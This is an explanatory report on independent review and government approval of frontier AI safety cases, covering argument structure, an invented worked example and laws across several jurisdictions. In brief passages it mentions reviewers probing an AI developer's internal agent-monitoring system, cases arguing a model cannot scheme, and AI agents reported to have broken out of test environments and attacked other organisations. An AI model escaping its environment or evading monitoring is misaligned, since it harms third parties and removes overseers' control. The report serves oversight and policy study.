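# Independent review and government approval of AI safety cases

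## What a safety case is and who prepares, reviews and approves it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written such cases for decades. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have proposed the same method for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The company that built a model would have to explain in writing why the model is safe to deploy, either internally or for outside users. Someone with no stake in the deployment would check the explanation, and someone with authority would then decide whether the model could be deployed.

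Most definitions of a safety case go back to the UK Ministry of Defence, which asks for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is acceptably safe. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, stress that a safety case is about outcomes. The developer has to explain why the tests it ran and the rules it followed leave the risk low enough, even if it ran the best available tests or followed every rule. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The argument holds only for the model version, users, safeguards and period it specifies.

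### Where the idea comes from

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the older approach, a regulator wrote detailed design rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that such rules gave operators little reason to work out for themselves how their plant could fail. Barrell, who was then in charge of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, observed in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that industry and legislators often look at gaps in the rules only after a major accident.

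The Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea exploded on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case. Regulations followed in November 1992, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation in British waters unless the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had accepted its safety case.

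It is hard to say whether this made platforms safer. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) put the industry's costs to the end of 1995 at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion and reported evidence of a substantial fall in risk. But the risk figures came from a limited number of safety cases, so they were largely the operators' own estimates. Of 21 companies surveyed, nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others credited Cullen's report. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly think they do.

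Serious work on applying safety cases to AI began in 2024. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) described how a developer might argue that its systems would not cause a catastrophe. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind added them to their safety policies.

Safety engineers have some reservations about AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers use the name but omit the most important practice, building the case from the first design decision through to retirement. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights only confirm this. AI developers tend to start the case once the model exists. The criticism fits much of the early work, but Buhl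 and colleagues tell developers to start the case when they plan a training run and to keep revising it after release.

### The parts, in one invented example

Every safety case has a top-level claim, the statement about safety that the document is meant to establish. That claim is too broad to prove directly, so the developer breaks it into narrower sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. The reasoning that links one level to the next is called an argument step.

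Suppose a company, Northgate, wants to sell access to a model, Heron (both invented). The government has said it will not accept the risk that Heron lets an amateur break into a water utility's control systems, which otherwise takes a trained attacker. Northgate's safety case is a much simplified adaptation of the cyberattack template in *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024).

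| Part | What Northgate writes |
|---|---|
| Top-level claim | For the next six months, Heron, running on Northgate's servers for paying subscribers, will not enable an amateur to break into a water utility's control systems. |
| Argument step 1 | An amateur could use Heron to find a flaw that nobody has published, or to exploit a published flaw that the utility has not repaired. If neither works, the top-level claim holds. |
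| Side claim to step 1 | There is no other way in. |
| Sub-claim A | Heron does not enable an amateur to find an unpublished flaw. |
| Argument step 2 | Practice tasks can stand in for real control software. Amateurs who fail the tasks with Heron's help would also fail at the real thing. |
| Side claim to step 2 | The practice tasks are no harder than the real work. |
| Evidence for A | Amateurs using Heron solved 4 of 40 tasks. Amateurs without it solved 3, and trained attackers 31. Three outside specialists judged the tasks easier than real control software. |
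| Sub-claim B | Northgate's security staff will stop any subscriber who tries to exploit a published flaw with Heron before the attack succeeds. |
| Argument step 3 | Mock attacks can stand in for real ones. If the staff stop the mock attackers, they will stop real ones. |
| Side claim to step 3 | The mock attackers are as skilled and as stealthy as real ones would be. |
| Evidence for B | Colleagues posing as attackers made 200 attempts. The security staff caught 196 in time. |

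A case most easily goes wrong in its side claims. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for writing and checking such arguments, want every step in the finished case to be deductive, meaning that if the sub-claims are true, the claim above them must be true too. Northgate can't conclude that "no amateur can get in" from "we looked at two routes and both are closed" unless those are the only two routes. Writing down that missing premise lets a critic challenge it.

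Clymer and colleagues would call sub-claim A an inability argument and sub-claim B a control argument. They illustrate four kinds of argument with a diamond that a robber might steal. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety (deference, which for AI means relying on the judgement of another, credible AI system). They expect developers to move through these in order as models grow stronger, since an inability argument fails once a model is capable enough to cause the harm. That shift has begun, as the example case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) relies heavily on control, whereas the earlier Google DeepMind case it builds on relied on inability.

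The last part is the defeater, a specific doubt that undermines a claim or a step in the argument if left unanswered. Suppose a reviewer notices that Northgate ran the 40 tasks on last month's version of Heron. Sub-claim A may still be true, but the evidence no longer supports it well. Bloomfield and Rushby call this undercutting. Northgate repeats the test on the version it means to sell, and the amateurs solve 5 of 40, which resolves the doubt. Now suppose the reviewer connects Heron to a free scanning program and finds that amateurs solve 22 of the tasks. This is a rebutting defeater, evidence that the claim is false. Better documentation can't resolve it, so Northgate has to change something, perhaps by blocking such connections, and then test again.

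The reviewer also points out that an amateur could have Heron write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Northgate therefore needs a third sub-claim, with its own evidence, to cover this route. Four mock attacks also got through. Northgate can probably reduce that number, but not to zero, and someone must accept or refuse the remaining risk, called residual risk.

Under the rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), an open doubt, or defeater, leaves the claim it touches and every claim above it unsupported until the developer refutes it or someone accepts it as a residual doubt. The password email alone therefore leaves Northgate's top-level claim unsupported, however good the results on the 40 tasks. Heron may still be safe, but the case needs more evidence or argument on this point, and Northgate may well be able to supply it.

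### Who prepares, who reviews, who decides

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer prepares the safety case before a major decision, an independent third party reviews it, and a decision-maker, such as a company board or a regulator, uses it to make that decision. When a government does the approving, the decision-maker is an approving official, who decides whether a system may be deployed and on what conditions.

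The developer writes the safety case because it has earlier and better information about its model than any regulator, and some of what its engineers know is hard to put on paper. Writing the case also makes the company responsible for finding adequate safeguards, which suits a field where rules go out of date quickly. According to *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, Cullen had a further reason. He wanted the document primarily to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic about safety, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator.

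People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to read ambiguous results in its favour, and a company with a product to launch has a financial interest in the conclusion. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) gives these two problems, confirmation bias and conflicted incentives, as the reason for outside review. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that competent outsiders are a good defence, but note that they usually become involved late and only from time to time, so the developer should look for defeaters (reasons the safety argument might be wrong) throughout.

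Clymer and colleagues go further and propose that outside experts write a rival "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that the decision-maker hears both sides, as a court would. They cite the inquiry into the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, an aircraft that had a safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities including the Ministry of Defence have already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the idea was meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Their correction of the history is fair, but it does not show that a well-funded opponent would find fewer flaws than a reviewer who has only the developer's document to work from.

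How much risk is acceptable is a decision for an official who can act on the public's behalf, not for the developer or the reviewer. It depends on the system's benefits as well as its possible harms, and Goemans and colleagues treat it as a value judgement made outside the safety case. Google DeepMind has similarly written that whether a given harm counts as severe is a question for society. Barrett and colleagues found this unhelpful when they reviewed the company's case that one of its models could not cause severe harm by scheming. Without a stated scale of harm, they had nothing to check the argument against and had to supply their own definition. Ideally, the official sets the threshold before the developer starts writing. Northgate had such a threshold from the outset, so the reviewer could hold Northgate to it.

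In practice, one party often fills more than one of these roles. Buhl and colleagues allow for a reviewer inside the company, or for a single regulator that both reviews and decides, and they do not think anyone should wait for a mature market of outside reviewers before starting. An internal team knows the model better than an outsider would but is less independent. In the offshore regime, HSE both assessed each case and accepted it. That can work when the regulator has the expertise, but outsiders then find it harder to tell a technical finding ("the evidence does not support this claim") from a policy choice ("we can accept that").

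### Reviewing, testing and auditing

Outsiders already do several kinds of AI safety work that are easy to confuse. A tester runs the model, which in the Heron example means giving the 40 tasks to a new group of amateurs and seeing whether they also solve about four. An auditor examines the company, and might check whether the security staff really work nights and weekends, or whether managers follow Northgate's written policy. The reviewer of a safety case asks whether the test results and audit findings, if they are all correct, are enough to justify the top-level claim.

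Northgate's safety case would fail because of the password email even if all its numbers were accurate. Rerunning the 40 tasks would not reveal that problem, and an auditor checking staff rotas would have no reason to look for it. Reviewers still need such checks, because without them they have to trust the developer's numbers. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect reviewers to reproduce selected tests, and they list a governance audit as one kind of evidence a safety case can include. Passing an outside test gives a developer one good piece of evidence, but the safety case as a whole still has to be reviewed.

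### How much power the official has

Officials' powers can range from a right to be informed to the authority to withdraw a product from the market, and "government approval" can loosely refer to most of that range. Asking what happens if the official does nothing helps distinguish these powers.

In the weakest arrangement, the developer only has to send in the safety case before releasing the model, and the regulator has no formal power to stop the release. Buhl and colleagues see some use in this as an interim step, because it gives the regulator practice at reading safety cases before releases depend on its decision. In a somewhat stronger arrangement, the regulator can block the release by objecting. British offshore rules treat drilling this way. The operator must give at least 21 days' notice before starting on a well, and may then go ahead unless the regulator objects.

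Acceptance reverses this. The operator of a new production platform normally has to submit its safety case at least six months ahead and cannot start until the regulator has accepted it. An overworked regulator therefore holds projects up, whereas under a power to object it would let them through by default. A licence goes further. It is permission to build or run something, and an approved safety case is one of the conditions for getting it, as in the nuclear industry. A licence can also carry other conditions and expire after a set time.

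The remaining power applies after deployment. Regulators in the British industries that Sujan and colleagues reviewed can withdraw permission to operate as well as withhold it, and an offshore platform must stop operating while its safety case is suspended. For an AI model, the usefulness of such an order depends on whether others can copy the model. Northgate runs Heron on its own servers and could switch it off the same afternoon. If it had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could have copied them, and Goemans and colleagues note that nobody can effectively take such a model offline. Officials who want control over an openly released model therefore have to exercise it before release.

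## What the law requires in review and approval

As of December 2026, only China, of the six jurisdictions compared here, requires a company to get official clearance before offering a new model to the public, and the Chinese review is mostly about banned content. The European Union comes closest to requiring a safety case, but developers can release a model without the regulator having accepted the document. California requires developers to publish how they manage risk, and New York will do so from January 2027. The US federal government and the United Kingdom have no statute on the matter.

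| | Must the developer write something like a safety case? | Must an outsider check it? | Must an official approve before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, a model report under the Code of Practice | Outsiders must test the model, with two exceptions, but need not review the argument | No, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model |
| China | No, but it must assess the service's security, mainly its content | No, the developer may assess itself | In practice yes, for services offered to the public |
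| United Kingdom | No | No | No |
| California | In part: a safety framework and a report on each new model | No | No |
| New York (from 1 January 2027) | In part, much as in California | No | No |
| US federal law | No | No | No |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Developers must evaluate these models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives the details. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show another adequate way of complying with the Act.

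A company that signs the Code must write a model report for each covered model. The report has to explain why the remaining risks are acceptable, what safety margin the company has allowed, and under what conditions the explanation would no longer hold. Such a report is in substance a safety case, without the formal structure of claims and sub-claims. Northgate, the invented company with the model Heron, could reuse its argument about water utilities but would have to add a good deal, because the Code also covers weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for each of these.

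The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith may send a shorter interim version and deliver the full report up to 15 business days later. Officials may therefore not see the whole argument until the public is already using the model.

The Code also requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model, with two exemptions. The first applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, another model whose risks the company has already assessed and found acceptable. The second applies if the company looked for evaluators early and could not find any, in which case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exemption is understandable while evaluators are scarce, though it weakens the rule when a company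 has the least outside evidence. Even when neither exemption applies, evaluators only have to test the model, so a gap in the argument like Northgate's password email could go unnoticed.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these requirements. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and order a company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can suspend a model but, unlike the British regulator of oil platforms, it cannot accept or reject a safety case beforehand.

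Complying with the Code also does not guarantee safety. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an example company framework based mainly on the Code and partly on California's law, but said it did not believe the example reduced risks to acceptable levels.

### China and the United Kingdom

Under Chinese rules in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before launch. The law calls this a filing, but it works much like an approval, because in practice the regulator examines the service and the company waits for its registration before opening to the public. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on their AI rules, counts "approval, licensing or filing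 requirements" as a single criterion, although a filing can mean anything from posting a document to waiting for permission.

The assessment mostly covers politically banned content, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The provider may do it alone or hire someone. China requires an official's approval but not a safety case, so Northgate could probably pass this review without showing that Heron does not help amateurs attack a water utility. The rules do not apply to a model that a company uses only internally.

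Britain requires neither independent review nor government approval of AI safety cases. It has required safety cases from nuclear plants and oil platforms for decades, but it has no AI statute in force. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. If the institute found a serious flaw in Heron, no AI statute would stop Northgate from releasing it.

### California and New York

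California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and states how far outsiders took part. The report may state that no outsiders took part. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

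*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains why the state stopped there. AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in the wrong practice, while waiting leaves people exposed. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later rules. It lets companies design their own risk management and public bodies check what they report. This is a reasonable way to learn, but a published framework need not contain an argument that any particular model is safe, and nobody has to accept it.

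In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors. SB 813 creates a voluntary state credential for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI companies and their models. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, neither law requires a developer to get an audit, although having one may reduce its legal liability.

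California's law may change soon. In November, Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended that the state make independent testing mandatory, license the auditors and take the power to order an emergency shutdown. None of the recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* would require an official to approve each release. The recommendations are not yet law, and legislators cannot introduce bills until 7 December.

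New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed that ban and brought the text close to California's law, though New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. The ban would have given a developer a strong reason to write a safety case, since it might have had to defend the release in court, but it would not have created an approving official either. Illinois has also passed a law modelled on California's.

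### Bills before Congress

At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets up only voluntary arrangements. The most developed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced on 23 July. It developed from the safety provisions of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that they split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees.

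The FRONTIER Act would place more requirements on larger developers. A company that has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it follows the framework. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending would also have to retain a verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

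This is closer to reviewing a safety case than anything now in force in the United States. The verifier would have access to unredacted records and staff, and would assess whether the safeguards are good enough. In one round of review, the company would have 14 days to respond to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on the response.

But the rounds follow the calendar, not the release schedule. If Northgate were big enough, it could receive its report in January, release Heron in March and not receive another report until July. The verifier would have to report sooner only if it decided that an earlier finding no longer held, and the Commerce Department could order an extra assessment. The main requirement for the release itself is a public report on the model, issued no later than release day.

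The bill's means of stopping a model is an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could use one to suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

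As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would make the emergency order the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Act would not itself require approval before release, and it would bar states, including California, from requiring on catastrophic-risk grounds that a model receive certification "or other approval" before release.

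Sexton's main complaint in *Check Before Launch* (2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, is that neither the FRONTIER Act nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide, before a model reaches the public, whether to block it. Sexton proposes mandatory vetting of each new frontier model, with a time-limited and reversible decision, and would bar any model that failed. Either licensed verifiers or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that now tests models voluntarily, could make the decision. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that championed the verifier approach and supports the bill, has a milder version of the same concern. It wants the government to be able to press companies to fix gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

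Other proposals are looser or stricter than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a looser one, a draft bill circulated by Anthropic under which the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. That would protect developers, including Anthropic, from arbitrary orders, but the government would have to prove the danger. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework is stricter. Independent auditors would verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, though the framework is an outline and not yet a bill.

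None of these is close to becoming law. The FRONTIER Act is still in committee, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte. The new version would override only less strict state laws, so a state could perhaps keep or add an approval rule. Democrats won both chambers in November, but President Trump opposes binding rules. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would be much harder because it takes 67 senators and 290 representatives.

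### What authority an approval power would need

A president cannot require licences for AI models by executive order alone. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would immediately have blocked a mandatory permit system without a plausible basis in statute. The June order avoided this problem by stating that it created no such system.

Stretching an old statute to cover AI is also risky. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants did not let it push the industry from coal towards other sources of energy. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that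 the doctrine would apply to the approval of AI models. They add that since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's own reading of an unclear statute. Congress would not have to list every power, but the statute would have to make clear that the agency can block a release.

The best-known candidate among existing statutes is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which the Biden administration used in 2023 to justify reporting rules for large training runs. Mark and Scher think the Act might support reporting, because it allows the government to collect information. But its purpose is to secure supplies for national defence, which is different from stopping a company from releasing software. Export control law lets the government restrict some models, as it did in June 2026, but it was not written as a general test of model safety.

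Even a clear statute could fail on free-speech grounds. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially skeptical of prior restraint, meaning a government order or permit requirement that stops speech before it happens. In 1971 the government failed to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers because it had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint. Mark and Scher read that case as requiring the government to show direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the nation. If courts judged a refusal to approve Heron by that standard, the government would usually lose.

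Mark and Scher expect courts to be more lenient. They argue that a model's weights may not be speech at all, because they are machine instructions that no human reads. The training code that engineers write and discuss is probably speech, as is the text that people produce with a model. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this. If the First Amendment does apply, a licensing system is an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts permit if there are clear standards, a prompt decision and access to a court, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal.

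The strictness of a court's review would then depend on whether the system regulates content. A test for dangerous conduct might count as content-neutral, and the government would then need only an important interest and a rule substantially related to it. Testing whether Heron writes out attack instructions involves examining text, so a court could well call that test content-based. The government would then need a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Mark and Scher rely here on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups without proof that they were planning an imminent attack.

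The argument is plausible, but probably too confident. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development. The paper concedes that speech and conduct are hard to separate in a system that acts by producing text, and that no clear precedent allows a restraint based on a speculative risk. Since the paper appeared, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic have broken out of test environments and attacked other organisations, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts. Those attacks fell far short of a catastrophe, but they strengthen the government's position by giving a judge some evidence of the danger.

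The fourth condition of the speech rules puts the burden of justification on the official who refuses approval, which fits badly with safety cases, where the developer has that burden. If Northgate left the password email unanswered, the official might have to explain, with evidence, why that route makes Heron dangerous, rather than just say that Northgate had not been convincing. A statute could reduce the conflict by requiring written reasons tied to a specific defeater and by setting a deadline for the decision, which would also meet the condition of promptness. It is unknown whether a court would accept this.

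### Should approval come before release?

The best argument for a mandatory decision is that the government already exercises control without one. Sexton points out that the White House restricts models case by case, without published standards, while developers can leave voluntary testing whenever they like. Companies and the public would both be better off knowing the test in advance. Sexton also notes that the United States vets medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public.

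The most common objection is that review is too slow. Frontier models appear every few months, while the Food and Drug Administration can take years to review a product. Writing the rules is also slow. Mark and Scher say a major regulation can spend 90 days in White House review, another 30 to 60 in public comment and 90 more in a second review, not counting the time to draft it and answer the comments. The total could reach eight months, and by then the tests may be out of date. Congress can shorten the process, and a deadline for each decision would help, so the objection is more about how to write the law than whether to have one.

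Concentration of power is harder to prevent through the design of the regime. Sexton, who favours vetting, admits that a future administration could use authority over releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Letting licensed verifiers decide would somewhat reduce the White House's influence, but the companies would be paying the verifiers. Just Security adds that large developers may welcome a mandatory regime because it would entrench their lead over smaller rivals.

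Another doubt, which underlies California's law, is that nobody yet knows enough to write good standards. This should be taken seriously, because there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents, even in older industries. But it matters less when a mistake can't be undone, as when a developer has published a model's weights. Prior approval is therefore most useful for open releases. The free-speech challenge may also be strongest there, because publishing a file looks more like speech than running a paid service does, even if Mark and Scher are right that the weights themselves are not protected.

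## Appointing a reviewer and giving it access

Almost no law requires an outsider to review an AI safety case, so developers mostly decide who reviews their cases, what the reviewer sees and what the reviewer may publish. Those decisions can matter as much as the reviewer's skill. If Northgate picks and pays the reviewer and hands over only its test scores, the reviewer may never learn that Northgate ran the tests on last month's version of Heron. An approving official who wants to rely on a review has to make these decisions, or at least find out how Northgate made them.

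### What the reviewer has to do

"Third-party assessment" can mean several different jobs, and the appointment should specify which the reviewer is taking on. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build frontier models, sorts the work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025).

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. An assessor can rerun a test to see whether the result can be reproduced, ask whether the test measures the right thing, or follow the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. The Forum calls the last of these a holistic review and counts the analysis of safety cases as a form of it. In Northgate's case, only a holistic review would be likely to find the password email.

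In robustness work, assessors use their own methods instead of the developer's. They might look for abilities that the developer never tested, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would. The reviewer who connected Heron to a free scanning program was doing robustness work.

Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks. The three specialists who judged the difficulty of Northgate's tasks did this kind of work. They helped build the safety case, so Northgate shouldn't also present them as its independent reviewers, however good they are.

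The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a holistic review has limits. Documents describe the safeguards engineers intended to build, and a reviewer who never tests the model can't tell whether those safeguards work. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model that is far from any dangerous threshold. This would save scarce reviewers' time, but developers usually measure the distance to the threshold themselves, so an outsider should at least check that measurement.

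### Who could review

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want a market of private auditors, both for-profit and non-profit. They argue that governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity or agility to keep standards high. Financial auditing shows that private firms can examine confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. One drawback is that commercial auditors need repeat business from the companies they examine. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could expect to do some of the auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions.

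A nonprofit evaluator has less reason to please a client. METR, which has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk assessments, takes donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations. But few such organisations exist, and none covers every field. When METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about automated research in 2026, it did not closely examine one important premise because it lacked expertise in areas such as cybersecurity and biological weapons. For Heron, METR would need a partner that understands water utilities. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting or consortia for this reason.

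A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, CAISI, can compare a model with classified information about real attackers that a private reviewer may never see. It also needs no fee from the developer. But its staff answer to ministers or political appointees, who may want a national company's product released or a disfavoured company's product held back. Both institutes test only by agreement, so they too depend on the companies' cooperation.

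In the United States, federally funded research and development centres could also do the work. These organisations, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do long-term technical work for a government sponsor. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of them to assess frontier models, while federal agencies with security clearance keep the final decision. It compares this arrangement with FedRAMP, the federal approval scheme for cloud services.

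The proposal is meant to fix a weakness in Executive Order 14409. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified threshold for a "covered frontier model", meaning one with advanced cyber capabilities, and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the right expertise is placed to catch a mistake. Research centres could provide that check. Their agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for funding, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but thinks the existing contracts keep the cost manageable.

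Separating the assessor from the decision-maker is a good idea. The centres would be independent of Northgate but not of the government, because the Defense Department funds them and the NSA is part of that department. A centre that depends on the department for its next contract might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold makes no sense. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so the centres would check how the government classifies a model, which is a much narrower job than reviewing a full safety case.

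In the newest arrangement, reviewers work inside the company. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the six as they would with colleagues, and that OpenAI has promised something similar.

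There is some evidence that working inside a company helps reviewers. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents working inside the company, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI in October, with similar results. A reviewer who only read a description of either system would probably have missed most of these vulnerabilities. But reviewers who share an office and a chat channel with a company's staff for months may adopt its assumptions or start hoping to work there.

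An official can use more than one of these. For Heron, it might be sensible to have a government institute lead the review, a specialist firm cover the water systems, and one or two people stationed at Northgate while the review lasts.

### Who selects and pays

At present, developers usually choose their own reviewers. Brundage and colleagues describe one-off, mostly secret contracts that let developers strongly influence what an assessor examines, when it does so and what it publishes. A developer that chooses freely can also learn which reviewers are lenient and hire those. Standard terms of engagement would make this harder. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would still choose their own verifiers, but only from a list of licensed ones.

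Having the official assign the reviewer would be safer. Northgate could object for a stated reason, such as the reviewer also working for a competitor, but it could not keep rejecting names until it got one it liked. But an official may know less than Northgate about who is competent, and a hostile official could assign a hostile reviewer.

Every way of funding the reviewer has a drawback. If Northgate pays, the budget grows with the industry, but the reviewer has a reason to keep Northgate happy. Donations avoid that problem, but donors have their own aims and can stop giving. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so donations can support serious work, at least for now. Taxpayers' money comes with political control. A levy on all frontier developers, collected and distributed by the official's office, looks like the best compromise, because Northgate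 would contribute but could not withhold the fee from a reviewer who annoyed it.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and auditing firms. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of listed American companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

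Strict rules on conflicts of interest would exclude some of the best candidates. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few people combine deep knowledge of a field such as biology with skill in drawing out everything a model can do, and many of those people have probably worked for a developer. The rules could instead ban current interests, such as shares in the developer or a role in writing the safety case, and require only disclosure of older ties.

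### How much the reviewer may see

The more a reviewer sees, the stronger the conclusion it can support. Brundage and colleagues make this explicit with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The level measures confidence in the auditor's finding, so an audit at a high level could still find that a company is unsafe.

| Level | Length | What the auditors may see | What they could still miss |
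|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an outside connection, plus selected documents | Undisclosed models, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Part of the model's internals, the unredacted safety case, logs, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, lasting concealment, sophisticated fraud |
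| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process, decision or member of staff | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, auditors run their own tests, with the model's safety filters on or off, but accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They could tell the official that amateurs using Heron still failed most of the 40 tasks. But they would have to believe Northgate if it said that the version they tested was the one it meant to sell.

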